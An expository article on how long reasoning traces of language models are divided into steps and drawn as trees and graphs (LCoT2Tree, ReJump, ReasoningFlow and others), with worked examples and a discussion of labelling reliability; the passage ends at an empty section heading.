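# The structure of long reasoning in language models, and which steps the answer needs

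## What a reasoning trace is and how it is divided into steps

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes between a question and its final answer. Reasoning models are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long trace before answering. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward. The traces often run to more than a hundred sentences, in which the model tries an approach, drops it, goes back to an earlier point and checks results. Much of the research on these traces is about which parts of the text the answer depends on. This matters for efficiency, because every word takes computing time, and for oversight, because people who read a trace to learn how a model reached its answer need to know which steps affected that answer.

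### How a model writes a trace

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in the whole sequence so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling procedure draws one token from those probabilities and adds it to the end, and the model runs again on the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

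S_{k+1} = S_k ⊕ M(S_k)

where S_0 is the user's question, M is the model and ⊕ means "append". Because M receives all of S_k, each new token depends on the question and on every token before it. The final answer comes out of the same loop as the trace.

Levy and colleagues compare the process to a person who solves a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word, so only the writing carries over to the next. The token sequence plays the same role for a model as the board does for the person. Real systems also keep a cache of intermediate results to save time, but they could recompute everything in it from the tokens. One run of the model can do only a limited amount of computation, but later runs can build on results already written in the tokens.

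A model can draw on any earlier step when it generates a later token, but it doesn't always do so. It can write out a calculation and then give an answer that would have been the same without that calculation.

### How traces became long

According to *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), researchers found in 2022 that a few worked examples, or just the instruction "Let's think step by step", led models to write intermediate steps and do better on complex tasks. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut such chains of steps short after each sentence and asked the model for the answer. The chains averaged four sentences. Having the full chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three of the eight tasks, but more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra word problems.

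Long traces came with reinforcement learning on final answers. DeepSeek-AI trained a model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero by sampling 16 responses to each question and scoring them by fixed rules. A mathematical answer had to match the known one, and a program had to pass its tests. A second reward, weighted equally, was for keeping the trace and the answer inside the required tags. Training then made responses that scored above the average of the 16 more likely and the others less likely. During training, accuracy on a 2024 high-school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, the average response grew steadily longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) identifies "wait" and "alternatively" as common signs that the model is reconsidering something it has written.

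Length and accuracy rose together, but some of the extra text may not have helped. The reward applied to the whole response, so training reinforced every sentence of a successful response, including the unnecessary ones. The reward also included no penalty for length. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, treat reasoning as a sequence of decisions and prove that, when the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, no finite expected stopping time is optimal. In practice, developers limit response length. DeepSeek-AI capped responses at 32,768 tokens and later at 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped when the cap went up. The company reports that the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, still reasons more than it needs to on simple questions.

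Smaller models learned to produce long traces through distillation, in which developers train a small model to reproduce the output of a larger one, including its traces. DeepSeek-AI released several distilled models, which researchers often study because they take little compute to run and are open to inspection. For the supervised part of R1's own training, the company gathered about 800,000 samples, and those on mathematics averaged 6,094 tokens. It kept only correct responses to the reasoning questions and discarded traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs, so some of the tidy layout of such traces results from this selection.

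### The benchmarks

Training on outcomes needs questions with checkable answers, and so does most research on traces. The same few collections, or benchmarks, recur:

- GSM8K: grade-school arithmetic problems told in words.
- MATH: competition mathematics; MATH-500 is a selection of 500 of its problems, in five levels of difficulty.
- AMC23: problems from the American Mathematics Competitions of 2023.
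- AIME 2024: 30 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder contest for high-school students.
- GPQA: graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology; GPQA-Diamond is a subset of 198.

Two other papers go beyond mathematics and science. *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces* (Chowdhury and Manocha, 2026) includes StrategyQA, whose questions require several pieces of everyday knowledge. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) includes ArgKP, a set of 24 debatable statements on which the model must take a side and give reasons.

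### Where one step ends and the next begins

To identify which steps matter, we first need to define a step. *TRACES* (2026) reviews the methods in use and finds no agreed definition.

According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the vast majority of studies treat each paragraph as a step, placing a boundary at every double line break. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) justifies this practice by citing PRM800K, an earlier dataset in which human annotators worked with steps on separate lines, but notes that few studies have explicitly tested the choice. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) provide some support in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*. They sorted paragraphs into seventeen kinds of reasoning and found that 82.2% fitted exactly one kind. Line breaks can also fall in the middle of a derivation or a piece of code, so *Reasoning Jury* counts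 a break only where it follows the end of a sentence.

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) treat each sentence as a step. They argue that sentences are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to combine separate steps. Lee and colleagues split a sentence further when its clauses serve different purposes. In their example, "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check", the first clause states a result and the second plans a check.

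Other researchers divide traces using discourse markers, words such as "so", "however" and "wait" that signal a turn in the reasoning. Zhai and colleagues split a trace at paragraph breaks, cut again before any sentence that opens with a marker, and merge pieces shorter than 12 words into the piece before. The list of markers may need to change with the model. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) reports that "therefore" is frequent in the traces of two model families but less so in those of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which often uses "need" to announce a subgoal. *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) used a list made for one model and found that 91.5% of the resulting steps matched those marked by GPT-5 Mini, a language model. Nearly all the mismatches were steps that the rule had failed to split.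 The comparison measures only how far two automatic methods agree, and GPT-5 Mini's own divisions may be wrong. *Reasoning Jury* warns that when a language model divides a long trace, the boundaries move from one attempt to the next and the model may alter the text as it copies it.

The choice of unit changes the count a good deal. When Chen and colleagues divided 100 traces by sentence instead of by paragraph, the number of units grew about 1.63 times. Across studies the spread is much wider:

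| Study | Unit | Model and questions | Average steps per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Sentence or clause | QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 455.6 |
| Bogdan and colleagues | Sentence | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, ten hard MATH problems | 144.2 |
| *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* | Marker words, short pieces merged | DS-Qw7B, GPQA | 62.1 |
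| Zhai and colleagues | Paragraph and marker words, short pieces merged | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 (correct traces only) | 32.4 |
| Chowdhury and Manocha | Numbered output or a fixed rule | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 12.3 |

Most rows differ in model and difficulty as well as in unit, so the table does not isolate the effect of segmentation. The last two rows come closest because they share a model and benchmark, yet one count is more than twice the other. On GSM8K the order reverses, with Zhai and colleagues counting 5.5 steps for this model and Chowdhury and Manocha counting 8.9. Differences in prompting probably account for part of this. A finding that half the steps in a trace are removable applies to steps as that study divides them, and may not hold for steps divided another way.

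### Forced answers, rollouts and distributions over answers

Researchers can find out what a partial trace leads to by cutting it after a chosen step and making the model answer at once, which gives a forced answer. Zhai and colleagues write a trace as r = (r_1, …, r_N) and the forced answer after step k as π(r_{1:k}, x), where π is the model and x the problem. To get this answer, they insert the marker that closes the trace, followed by a short request for the answer. Bogdan and colleagues instead append the opening words of a concluding sentence and let the model fill in the result.

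Researchers can instead cut the trace at a chosen point and let the model continue to a final answer. Each newly sampled continuation is called a rollout. A forced answer reflects what the model can conclude from the text already written, whereas a rollout also reflects what the model writes next, so the two methods can give different results for the same step.

Sampling involves chance, so researchers repeat it. Bogdan and colleagues collect 100 forced answers and 100 rollouts at each sentence. The share of runs that end in each answer estimates that answer's probability. If these probabilities change when a step is added, the step has had an effect.

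A common measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a distribution P without the step and a distribution Q with it,

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)]

where the sum runs over all answers a. Suppose a question attracts only two answers, "twenty" and "nineteen". Without a certain step, 90% of rollouts end in "twenty" and 10% in "nineteen". With the step, the shares are 10% and 90%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.9), or about 1.98 − 0.22 = 1.76. Had the step moved "twenty" only from 90% to 85%, the divergence would have been about 0.01, and with no change at all it would have been zero.

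The measure doesn't depend on which answer is correct. A step that moved the model from 90% "nineteen" to 90% "twenty" would also score 1.76. In general, the score does depend on which distribution comes first in the formula.

### A nine-step example

The trace below was written for illustration and adapts a case from Bogdan and colleagues. The problem is to find how many binary digits, or bits, the base-16 number 66666 has. Base 16 uses sixteen digits where ordinary notation uses ten, and four bits are enough to write any of the sixteen.

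1. There are five digits.
2. Each is four bits, so multiply.
3. 5 × 4 = 20.
4. Wait, leading zeros do not count.
5. The first 6 is 0110, three bits.
6. 3 + 16 = 19.
7. Check: the number is 419,430.
8. It lies between 2^18 = 262,144 and 2^19 = 524,288, so 19 bits.
9. The answer is 19.

The original is far longer. In it, the model first gets 20, then converts the number to decimal and gets 19. It repeats the arithmetic because the two results conflict. It doesn't suggest that leading zeros explain the difference until the 67th sentence.

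Each sentence is numbered here as one step. Splitting only before "Wait" would give two steps, the first ending at 20 and the second containing the rest.

Steps 5 and 6 reach 19 by counting three bits for the first digit and sixteen for the other four. Steps 7 and 8 reach 19 from the size of the number, without using steps 5 and 6. If either pair were removed, the other would still give the correct answer. Steps 1 to 3 end in a wrong result, but step 6 gets its 16 from the digit count in step 1 and the four bits per digit in step 2. Step 9 only repeats the answer that both pairs reached. This overlap makes it hard to say which of the nine steps the answer needed.

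## Drawing a trace as a tree or a graph

The steps of a trace are written in sequence, but a step can depend on several earlier steps or on none. In the nine-step example, step 6 draws on steps 1, 2 and 5, while steps 7 and 8 use none of the earlier work. Several research groups have drawn traces as diagrams to show such relations. Each step, or group of steps, becomes a node, and links join related nodes. The diagrams differ in what a node contains, what a link means and how many links can lead into one node. Those choices determine whether a diagram can show that the model returned to an earlier idea, or that two separate arguments led to the same answer.

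### Stages in a line

The simplest scheme has no links. For *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, researchers read traces of DeepSeek-R1 by hand and found four stages that come in a fixed order:

1. Problem definition: the model restates the task and names what it has to find.
2. Bloom: the model breaks the problem into parts and works through them to an interim answer. This is usually the longest stage.
3. Reconstruction: the model reconsiders something from the bloom and may give a new interim answer. This stage can repeat many times.
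4. Final decision: the model expresses confidence and states its answer.

One example is a GSM8K question about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half as much white. R1 reaches the answer, three bolts, in the bloom. In three reconstructions it then re-examines what "half that much" refers to and gets three bolts each time. The researchers call this repetition rumination. Other reconstructions are "reblooms", in which the model breaks the problem down in a new way and completes that approach, or abandonments, in which it drops a new idea before finishing.

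The nine-step example has no problem definition. Steps 1 to 3 are the bloom, steps 4 to 6 are a first reconstruction, steps 7 and 8 are a second that uses a new method, and step 9 is the final decision.

A line of stages can't show a link between two distant cycles. In another of the researchers' examples, R1 counts the ways to seat eight people around a table when three of them want to sit together. It first gets the correct answer, 720. In cycle 2 it fixes one person's seat and gets 240, and in cycle 13 it returns to the fixed seat and gets 240 again. The diagram places cycle 13 after cycle 12, with no link back to cycle 2. Lee and colleagues point out that the scheme also can't record a short check inside the bloom.

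### LCoT2Tree

A tree adds a link from each node to exactly one parent, except for the root, which has none. *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents LCoT2Tree, a program that turns a trace into a tree in five stages. The language model DeepSeek-V3 carries out the first, third and fourth stages.

1. The language model condenses the trace into a numbered sketch of the steps that led to the answer. Its instructions tell it to leave out backtracking, rechecks and errors.
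2. The program cuts the trace into fragments, called thoughts, at cue words. For three of the five models studied, the cues are "Alternatively", "Hmm", "Wait" and four phrases containing "verify".
3. The language model matches each thought to one or more steps of the sketch. The number of the sketch step becomes the thought's depth in the tree.
4. The language model compares each thought with the one just before it and labels it as continuation, exploration, backtracking or verification.
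5. The program places the thoughts in order. If a thought starts deeper than the latest node, it becomes that node's child. Otherwise the program goes back to the most recent node one level above the thought's starting depth and begins a new branch there. A thought that covers several sketch steps becomes a chain of nodes.

The standard cue words would cut the nine-step example only before "Wait". Suppose that "Check" is also a cue. There are then three thoughts: A (steps 1 to 3), B (steps 4 to 6) and C (steps 7 to 9). Suppose too that the sketch reads: (1) count the digits, (2) count the bits in each digit, (3) add them up. Thought A covers all three sketch steps and thought B covers the last two. Thought C reaches the total by a route that isn't in the sketch, but the instructions forbid an empty match, so the language model would probably assign it to sketch step 3. The result is this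 tree:

```
question                                   depth 0
└─ A1  five digits                         depth 1
   ├─ A2  four bits for each digit         depth 2
   │  └─ A3  5 × 4 = 20                    depth 3
   └─ B2  the first digit has three bits   depth 2  backtracking
      ├─ B3  3 + 16 = 19                   depth 3
      └─ C3  the number's size gives 19    depth 3  verification
```

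When B arrives, the latest node is A3 at depth 3. B starts at depth 2, so the program goes back and puts it under A1, the most recent node at depth 1. C starts at depth 3, so it goes under B2, the most recent node at depth 2. But the check in C doesn't use the claim in B2. In this kind of tree, a node's position shows how far along the solution it is, and its parent need not be a premise.

The labels have a similar problem, because they come from comparing a thought with the text just before it, which may not be its parent. B is labeled "backtracking" because it corrects the 20 in A3, but its link comes from the digit count in A1, which B keeps. The tree also can't show whether a thought is right. Jiang and colleagues describe traces that have a sound structure but reach wrong answers because the model misread the problem or miscalculated.

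### ReJump

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReJump*, separate two things that LCoT2Tree combines: how the parts of a solution depend on one another, and the order in which the trace visits them. The first is a tree. Each node is a partial solution, and a link means that the parent is a direct prerequisite for the child. The second is a walk over the tree, which the researchers write as a list of visited nodes (i_0, i_1, …, i_K). Each move in the walk has one of three labels:

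- calc: the model works out a partial solution.
- verify: the model returns to a node to check it.
- backtrack: the model returns to a node and tries another path from there.

The walk can jump between nodes that have no link between them, which gives the method its name. The nine-step example has this tree:

```
start
├─ a  five digits
│  └─ b  four bits for each digit
│     ├─ c  5 × 4 = 20
│     └─ d  the first digit has three bits
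│        └─ e  3 + 16 = 19
└─ f  the number is 419,430
   └─ g  between 2^18 and 2^19, so 19 bits
```

The walk over it is:

```
start -calc→ a -calc→ b -calc→ c -backtrack→ b -calc→ d -calc→ e
      -backtrack→ start -calc→ f -calc→ g -verify→ e
```

The walk visits *start*, *b* and *e* twice each, so it shows the returns to earlier points, while the tree stays the same. The last move records that the 19 in *g* confirms the 19 in *e*.

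Zeng and colleagues compute six measures from a tree and its walk. Most of these measures use "derived solutions", which are the points where the walk reaches a leaf (a node with no children) by calculation. In the example, these are *c*, *e* and *g*.

| Measure | Definition | Nine-step example |
|---|---|---|
| Solution count | Number of leaves | 3 |
| Jump distance | Average number of tree links between one derived solution and the next | (3 + 6) / 2 = 4.5 |
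| Success rate | Share of derived solutions that are correct | 2/3 |
| Verification rate | Share of moves labelled verify | 1/10 |
| Overthinking rate | Share of derived solutions that come after the first correct one | 1/3 |
| Forgetting rate | Share of traces that reach the same leaf twice by calculation | This trace does not |

These values depend on how we read steps 7 and 8. The drawing above treats them as a new solution, but the text of the trace also supports reading them as only a check on *e*. In that case, nodes *f* and *g* would disappear, the success rate would fall to 1/2, the jump distance would fall to 3 and the overthinking rate would be zero.

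ReJump still gives each node one parent, so the two routes to 19 end in separate leaves, and the tree has no node for a conclusion that rests on both. The verify move connects them only in the walk.

### Directed acyclic graphs

In a directed acyclic graph, or DAG, a node can have several parents, links run one way, and no route along them leads back to its starting point. When a trace is drawn as a DAG, each link runs from an earlier step to a later one, so there can be no loops. For example, a route that leaves step 4 can only reach steps 5 and later.

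A DAG cannot contain loops, so it records a return to an earlier idea as a new node. If the model returns in sentence 50 to an idea from sentence 10, sentence 50 gets its own node, and a link from 10 to 50 can have a label such as "restate". ReJump records this return as a second visit to the same node. Its walk can loop because it is a list of visits, separate from the tree. Graphs that merge repeated steps into one node can also contain loops, but they lose the order of the steps.

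*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* argues for directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) over trees because a tree can't show several lines of reasoning meeting in one step. To build the graph, a language model goes through the steps in order and chooses one or more parents for each. The only options are the earlier steps on the current branch and a few endpoints of other branches. This limit keeps the prompt short, but a step that reuses one from the middle of an abandoned branch can't be linked to it. The researchers then collapse every unbranched chain into one "super-node".

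They use the graphs to compare pairs of traces that both reached the correct answer. A language model summarises each super-node to outline the whole trace, and separately reads the full text of the main path from the first step to the answer. It then judges which trace is better organised and which has better individual steps.

The links in these graphs have no labels, so a step that follows from another looks the same as a step that checks it. In the nine-step example, suppose step 4 attaches to step 2, where the error began. If step 7 attaches to step 1, because it starts a fresh calculation, then steps 6 and 8 can merge in step 9, and the graph has six super-nodes. If step 7 attaches to step 6, because it checks the 19, then steps 4 to 9 form one chain, and the graph has three super-nodes and no merging.

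### ReasoningFlow

Lee and colleagues put labels on both nodes and links in their scheme, ReasoningFlow. Its nodes are sentences or clauses. One label, Context, is for the user's own text, and eight others are for the text of the trace:

| Label | What the step does |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Derives something new from earlier steps |
| Planning | Announces what comes next |
| Reflection | Comments on earlier steps, or expresses doubt or satisfaction |
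| Fact | Brings in outside knowledge, such as a law or a constant |
| Restatement | Repeats part of the question or an earlier step |
| Assumption | Takes something as true for the moment |
| Example | Gives a concrete case of a general idea |
| Conclusion | Gives an interim or final answer to the question |

The 14 link labels fall into four groups. All links run forward in the text.

| Group | Label and what it joins |
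|---|---|
| Reason | *infer*: premise to result; *execute*: plan to the step that carries it out; *restate*: original to repetition; *elaborate-fact*: general fact to detail; *exemplify*: idea to example |
| Plan | *proceed*: a step to the plan it leads to; *verify*: a step to the plan for checking it; *decompose*: plan to subplan; *backtrack*: plan to alternative plan |
| Reflect | *positive*, *negative*, *uncertain*: a step to a comment that approves of it, rejects it or doubts it |
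| Validate | *support*: a step to a later one that reaches the same claim independently; *attack*: a step to a later one that contradicts or corrects it |

A step should have incoming links from everything a reader needs to judge it, and from nothing else. Each Conclusion must also link to all earlier Conclusions about the same question, through *support* or *attack*. The table below gives one reasonable labelling of the nine-step example. Steps 2 and 7 are each split into two nodes because their parts have different functions.

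| Node | Text | Label | Links into the node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | There are five digits. | Reasoning | *infer* from the question |
| 2a | Each is four bits, | Fact | none |
| 2b | so multiply. | Planning | *proceed* from 1 and 2a |
| 3 | 5 × 4 = 20. | Conclusion | *infer* from 1 and 2a; *execute* from 2b |
| 4 | Wait, leading zeros do not count. | Fact | none |
| 5 | The first 6 is 0110, three bits. | Reasoning | *infer* from the question and 4 |
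| 6 | 3 + 16 = 19. | Conclusion | *infer* from 1, 2a and 5; *attack* from 3 |
| 7a | Check: | Planning | *verify* from 6 |
| 7b | the number is 419,430. | Reasoning | *infer* from the question; *execute* from 7a |
| 8 | It lies between 2^18 and 2^19, so 19 bits. | Conclusion | *infer* from 7b; *support* from 6; *attack* from 3 |
| 9 | The answer is 19. | Conclusion | *support* from 6 and 8; *attack* from 3 |

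Step 6 corrects step 3, but the *attack* link runs from step 3 to step 6 because links can only run forward. Like the ReJump tree, this graph shows that step 6 reuses material from the failed first attempt and that the check in steps 7 and 8 uses only the question. Unlike either of the trees above, it also shows that steps 6 and 8 each support the final answer separately.

The scheme does not distinguish between calculation, deduction and generalising from examples, and labels them all *infer*. Its links also record only how the text presents its argument. An *infer* link from step 5 to step 6 means that a reader would take step 5 as a premise for step 6, but the model may have produced "19" in some other way.

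Bogdan and colleagues also sort sentences into eight categories, by their role in the solution as a whole.

### Graphs of checked puzzle claims

In all the schemes so far, the drawing doesn't show whether a step is true. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models*, used grid puzzles, where a program can check this. They gave models 21 types of puzzle, including Sudoku, and computed their graph measures on one type, Tents.

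Each node is one claim from one sentence, such as "the cell at row 3, column 4 is 9". A link joins a premise to the claim that follows from it, or a claim to its repetition. A program compares each claim with the rules, the clues and the known solution, and marks it right or wrong. It skips claims about the partly filled grid, such as "there is already a 4 in column 5", because their truth can change as the grid is filled in. On average, such claims made up at most 14% of the total for any model and grid size.

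Berdoz and colleagues pick out two parts of each graph. The solution subgraph contains the first statement of every claim in the solution and everything that leads to those statements. The verification subgraph contains the claims that come after the solution claims, along with any premises used only for those later claims.

Their efficiency measure, η, describes how far the reasoning concentrates on a few claims. It imagines a quantity of "logical mass" flowing through the graph:

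- V is the set of nodes, and |V| is their number.
- C* is the smallest set of claims that states the whole solution, and |C*| is their number.
- One unit of mass starts out, divided equally among the nodes with no incoming links.
- At each node, the mass divides equally among the outgoing links. Mass that reaches a node with no outgoing links leaves the graph.
- m(v) is the total mass that passes through node v.
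- p(v) is m(v) divided by the sum of m over all nodes, so the values of p add up to 1.

The spread of the flow is its entropy, a measure that is highest when all the values of p are equal:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

The efficiency is then

η = (ln |V| − H) / (ln |V| − ln |C*|)

The numerator is zero when the flow is equal at every node, because H is then ln |V|. The denominator is the value the numerator would have if the flow were spread equally over only |C*| nodes. η is meant to lie between 0 and 1 for solved puzzles.

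In a toy graph, four clues lead to a claim x, and x leads to a claim y. The solution consists of x and y.

```
clue 1 ─┐
clue 2 ─┤
        ├─→ x ─→ y
clue 3 ─┤
clue 4 ─┘
```

Each clue starts with a mass of 1/4. All of it flows through x and then y, so m is 1 for both. The sum of m is 4 × 1/4 + 1 + 1 = 3, which makes p equal to 1/12 for each clue and 1/3 for x and for y. The entropy is

H = 4 × (1/12) ln 12 + 2 × (1/3) ln 3 ≈ 0.828 + 0.732 ≈ 1.561

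With |V| = 6 and |C*| = 2,

η ≈ (1.792 − 1.561) / (1.792 − 0.693) ≈ 0.21

If clue 1 also leads to a claim z that the model never uses, half of clue 1's mass flows to z, and η falls to about 0.19. The researchers wanted detours to lower the score in this way.

Any single chain has an η of zero, however direct it is. If one clue leads to x and x leads to y, all the mass passes through every node, so the flow is equal everywhere, H is ln 3, and η is zero. The formula gives high scores to graphs in which many starting points feed into a few later claims, and such graphs may contain detours. That behavior doesn't match Berdoz and colleagues' description of low entropy as flow concentrated on a single path.

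The value of η also depends heavily on how researchers treat the solution. For traces from three models, average η was between 0.82 and 0.95 when the graph included solution claims extracted by fixed rules, and about 0.15 for all three when it left them out. The ranking of traces is more stable. Seven other ways of dividing the mass produced rankings that correlated with the original at 0.78 to 0.99.

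### How reliable the labels are

Every scheme in this section uses a language model for at least part of the labelling. In Thoughtology, researchers found the four stages by hand, then used GPT-4o to mark them in 400 traces. They inspected the results but gave no figure for agreement. Berdoz and colleagues use a program to check whether a claim is true, but they use language models to identify which claims the trace makes and which claims follow from which. When they examined 200 inferences by hand, 75.5% were fully correct, and most of the others lacked a premise.

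Jiang and colleagues show that a classifier can use LCoT2Tree's trees to predict whether an answer is correct, but they report no comparison with trees made by people. The trees contain useful information, but a tree with many steps attached to the wrong parents could still help with prediction, for example through its size or number of branches.

Zeng and colleagues tested their extraction, which uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. They compared 82 extracted drawings with known correct ones. The average similarity was 0.943 for the trees and 0.940 for the walks, where 1 is a perfect match. But the researchers had designed the correct drawings first, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro write traces to fit them and people correct the text, so real traces may be harder to read. The similarity scores also don't measure content. The tree score counts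 the nodes that must be inserted or deleted to turn one tree into the other, and the walk score compares only how often each kind of move follows each other kind. In a second test, on real traces from MATH-500, people judged about 80% of the drawings correct on the first attempt. For at least 90% of traces, one of three attempts was correct, but in ordinary use nobody would know which one to keep.

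ReasoningFlow has the most thorough checks. Four of its designers labelled 31 traces by hand, two people to a trace, working separately. Lee and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement observed and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. For links, the researchers considered every pair of nodes and counted "no link" as a fifteenth category. Most pairs have no link, but alpha allows for this, because two people who rarely draw links would also agree often by chance.

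For automatic labelling, they also report F1, which combines the share of the machine's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that the machine found. F1 gives no credit for agreeing that a pair has no link.

| Comparison | Measure | Nodes | Links |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person with another | alpha | 0.885 | 0.919 |
| Best language model with people | alpha | 0.820 | 0.677 |
| Best language model with people | F1 | 0.865 | 0.646 |
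| Automatic labels with one person's corrections of them | F1 | 0.909 | 0.869 |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison, since they use the same measure. The best language models come close to people on nodes but fall well short on links. The last row is higher mainly because of how the graphs were checked. One person took the finished automatic graphs of 30 traces and changed whatever looked wrong, which likely left doubtful links in place. Lee and colleagues expect labelling from scratch to give lower scores.

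The human agreement figures are also limited, because the annotators had designed the scheme and both people in each pair worked from the same division into steps. High agreement shows that the categories are clear to people who know them well, but not that people would divide a trace in the same places. The language models also received the human division when they were tested against people. In the main collection of 1,260 traces they had to divide the traces themselves, and they tended to use smaller steps than people do. For 289 of those traces, the stronger labeller repeatedly failed to return a result, so a weaker one, with an F1 of 0.583 on links, drew the links.

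Errors in single links matter most when a question concerns a long path, such as whether an early mistake reached the final answer. If each link independently had a 90% chance of being right, a path of ten links would be entirely right only about 35% of the time. Errors affect counts of single labels, such as the number of Planning steps in a trace, much less. Hindsight may also distort the drawing, because LCoT2Tree's sketch and ReJump's tree both come from a language model that has already seen the whole trace, including the final answer. A step that looked promising when the reasoning model wrote it may appear in the drawing as a dead end from the beginning.

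## What the graphs show about branching, looping and correctness

### The size and shape of traces

Reasoning traces differ widely in length, but their steps draw on a similar number of earlier steps. Lee and colleagues automatically labelled 1,260 traces from three reasoning models (QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B) and two models without long-reasoning training (Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3). Traces averaged 455.6 nodes for QwQ-32B on AIME 2024 and 29.2 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on ArgKP. For every pairing of model and benchmark, nodes had an average of between 1.3 and 2.0 incoming links. The nine-step example is also in this range, with 21 links into 11 nodes, or about 1.9 per node.

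An average above one link per step means that some steps combine lines of reasoning, but most steps use very little of the text before them. A step halfway through a QwQ trace on AIME has more than 200 earlier steps available and typically links to one or two. The number of premises is even smaller, because some links come from plans or lead to comments.

To compare models, Lee and colleagues counted triplets, each made up of a node's label, the label of a link leaving it, and the label of the node at the other end. The triplet Reasoning–*verify*–Planning, for example, means that the model derived something and then planned to check it. The share of each triplet in a model's traces gives a distribution, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far two distributions P and Q differ:

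JSD(P, Q) = ½ D_KL(P ‖ M) + ½ D_KL(Q ‖ M), where M = ½ (P + Q)

Unlike the KL divergence, the Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same value whichever distribution comes first. It was 0.083 between the triplet distributions of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-V3, but only 0.010 between those of their reasoning counterparts, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. For scale, if there were only two kinds of triplet, a split of 30% to 70% in one model and 70% to 30% in the other would give about 0.08 with natural logarithms. Splits of 43% to 57% and 57% to 43% would give about 0.01.

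The two reasoning models have different base models and may have had different training data, so training for long reasoning may lead models toward a common style. But a triplet covers only one link, so two traces with the same mix of triplets could still branch in different places or reach very different depths.

Subject matter affected the graphs more than the choice of model did. When Lee and colleagues plotted each pairing of model and benchmark by its triplets, the points clustered mainly by benchmark. Mathematics traces had more chains of deduction, in which one Reasoning step leads to another. Science traces more often had one Conclusion supporting another, which happens when a model reaches the same answer again. Traces on debatable statements had many plans in a row, because the model listed its arguments one after another.

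The graphs also show how models use assumptions. In a depth-first search, the model follows one option through before turning to the next. For example, it may assume that a number is even and later assume that it is odd. Lee and colleagues found 2,514 patterns of this kind, an average of two per trace, mostly by looking for links from one Assumption node to another. In a proof by contradiction, a later step refutes an assumption. They found only 161 of these, or about one for every eight traces. Together, the two patterns covered 41.9% of all Assumption nodes.

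### Loops in hidden states

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Topology of Reasoning*, built graphs that can contain loops, using the model's hidden states instead of its words. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a model computes for a token at one of its layers. The method has three stages:

1. The researchers split each trace at line breaks and average the hidden states of the tokens in each step. They usually take these from a layer 90% of the way through the model.
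2. They pool the steps from all the questions and sort them into 200 clusters with k-means, a procedure that groups points lying close together.
3. Each cluster becomes a node, and links join the nodes in the order in which the trace visits them.

A loop occurs when a trace leaves a cluster and later comes back to it. Two neighbouring steps in the same cluster don't count.

The clusters group similar operations. On GSM8K, one cluster contained multiplications, another additions, and a third steps starting with "wait". The additions included a total of chairs (22 + 66 = 88) and a total of sofas (20 + 64 = 84). If a trace added up the chairs, multiplied by a price and then added up the sofas, it would contain a loop, even though it never went back to an earlier result. A loop in this kind of graph therefore means that the model returned to a similar kind of step, but not necessarily to the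 same idea.

Minegishi and colleagues compared the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with its base model, Qwen2.5-32B. For each trace, they counted repeat visits to the cluster it revisited most. The reasoning model averaged about five, more than the base model. The share of traces with at least one loop rose with problem difficulty, from GSM8K to MATH-500 to AIME 2024.

Length could explain much of this, because a longer trace has more chances to return to a cluster, and the main comparisons don't hold length fixed. If each step fell into one of the 200 clusters at random, a 20-step trace would contain a loop more than half the time, and a 60-step trace almost always would.

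The researchers suggest that loops help the model refine its reasoning. As evidence, they report that loop counts and accuracy both rose with size across four distilled models tested on AIME 2024. However, the share of traces with a loop reached 100% in the model with 14 billion parameters and was slightly lower in the more accurate one with 32 billion. The 14-billion-parameter model sometimes switched languages mid-trace, which the researchers think created loops without improving the reasoning.

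Models loop more and are less accurate on hard problems than on easy ones, but large models loop more and are more accurate than small ones. Neither comparison shows how looping affects accuracy, because difficulty can cause both loops and errors, and a larger model may loop more and also be better at mathematics for other reasons.

### Predicting correct answers from shape

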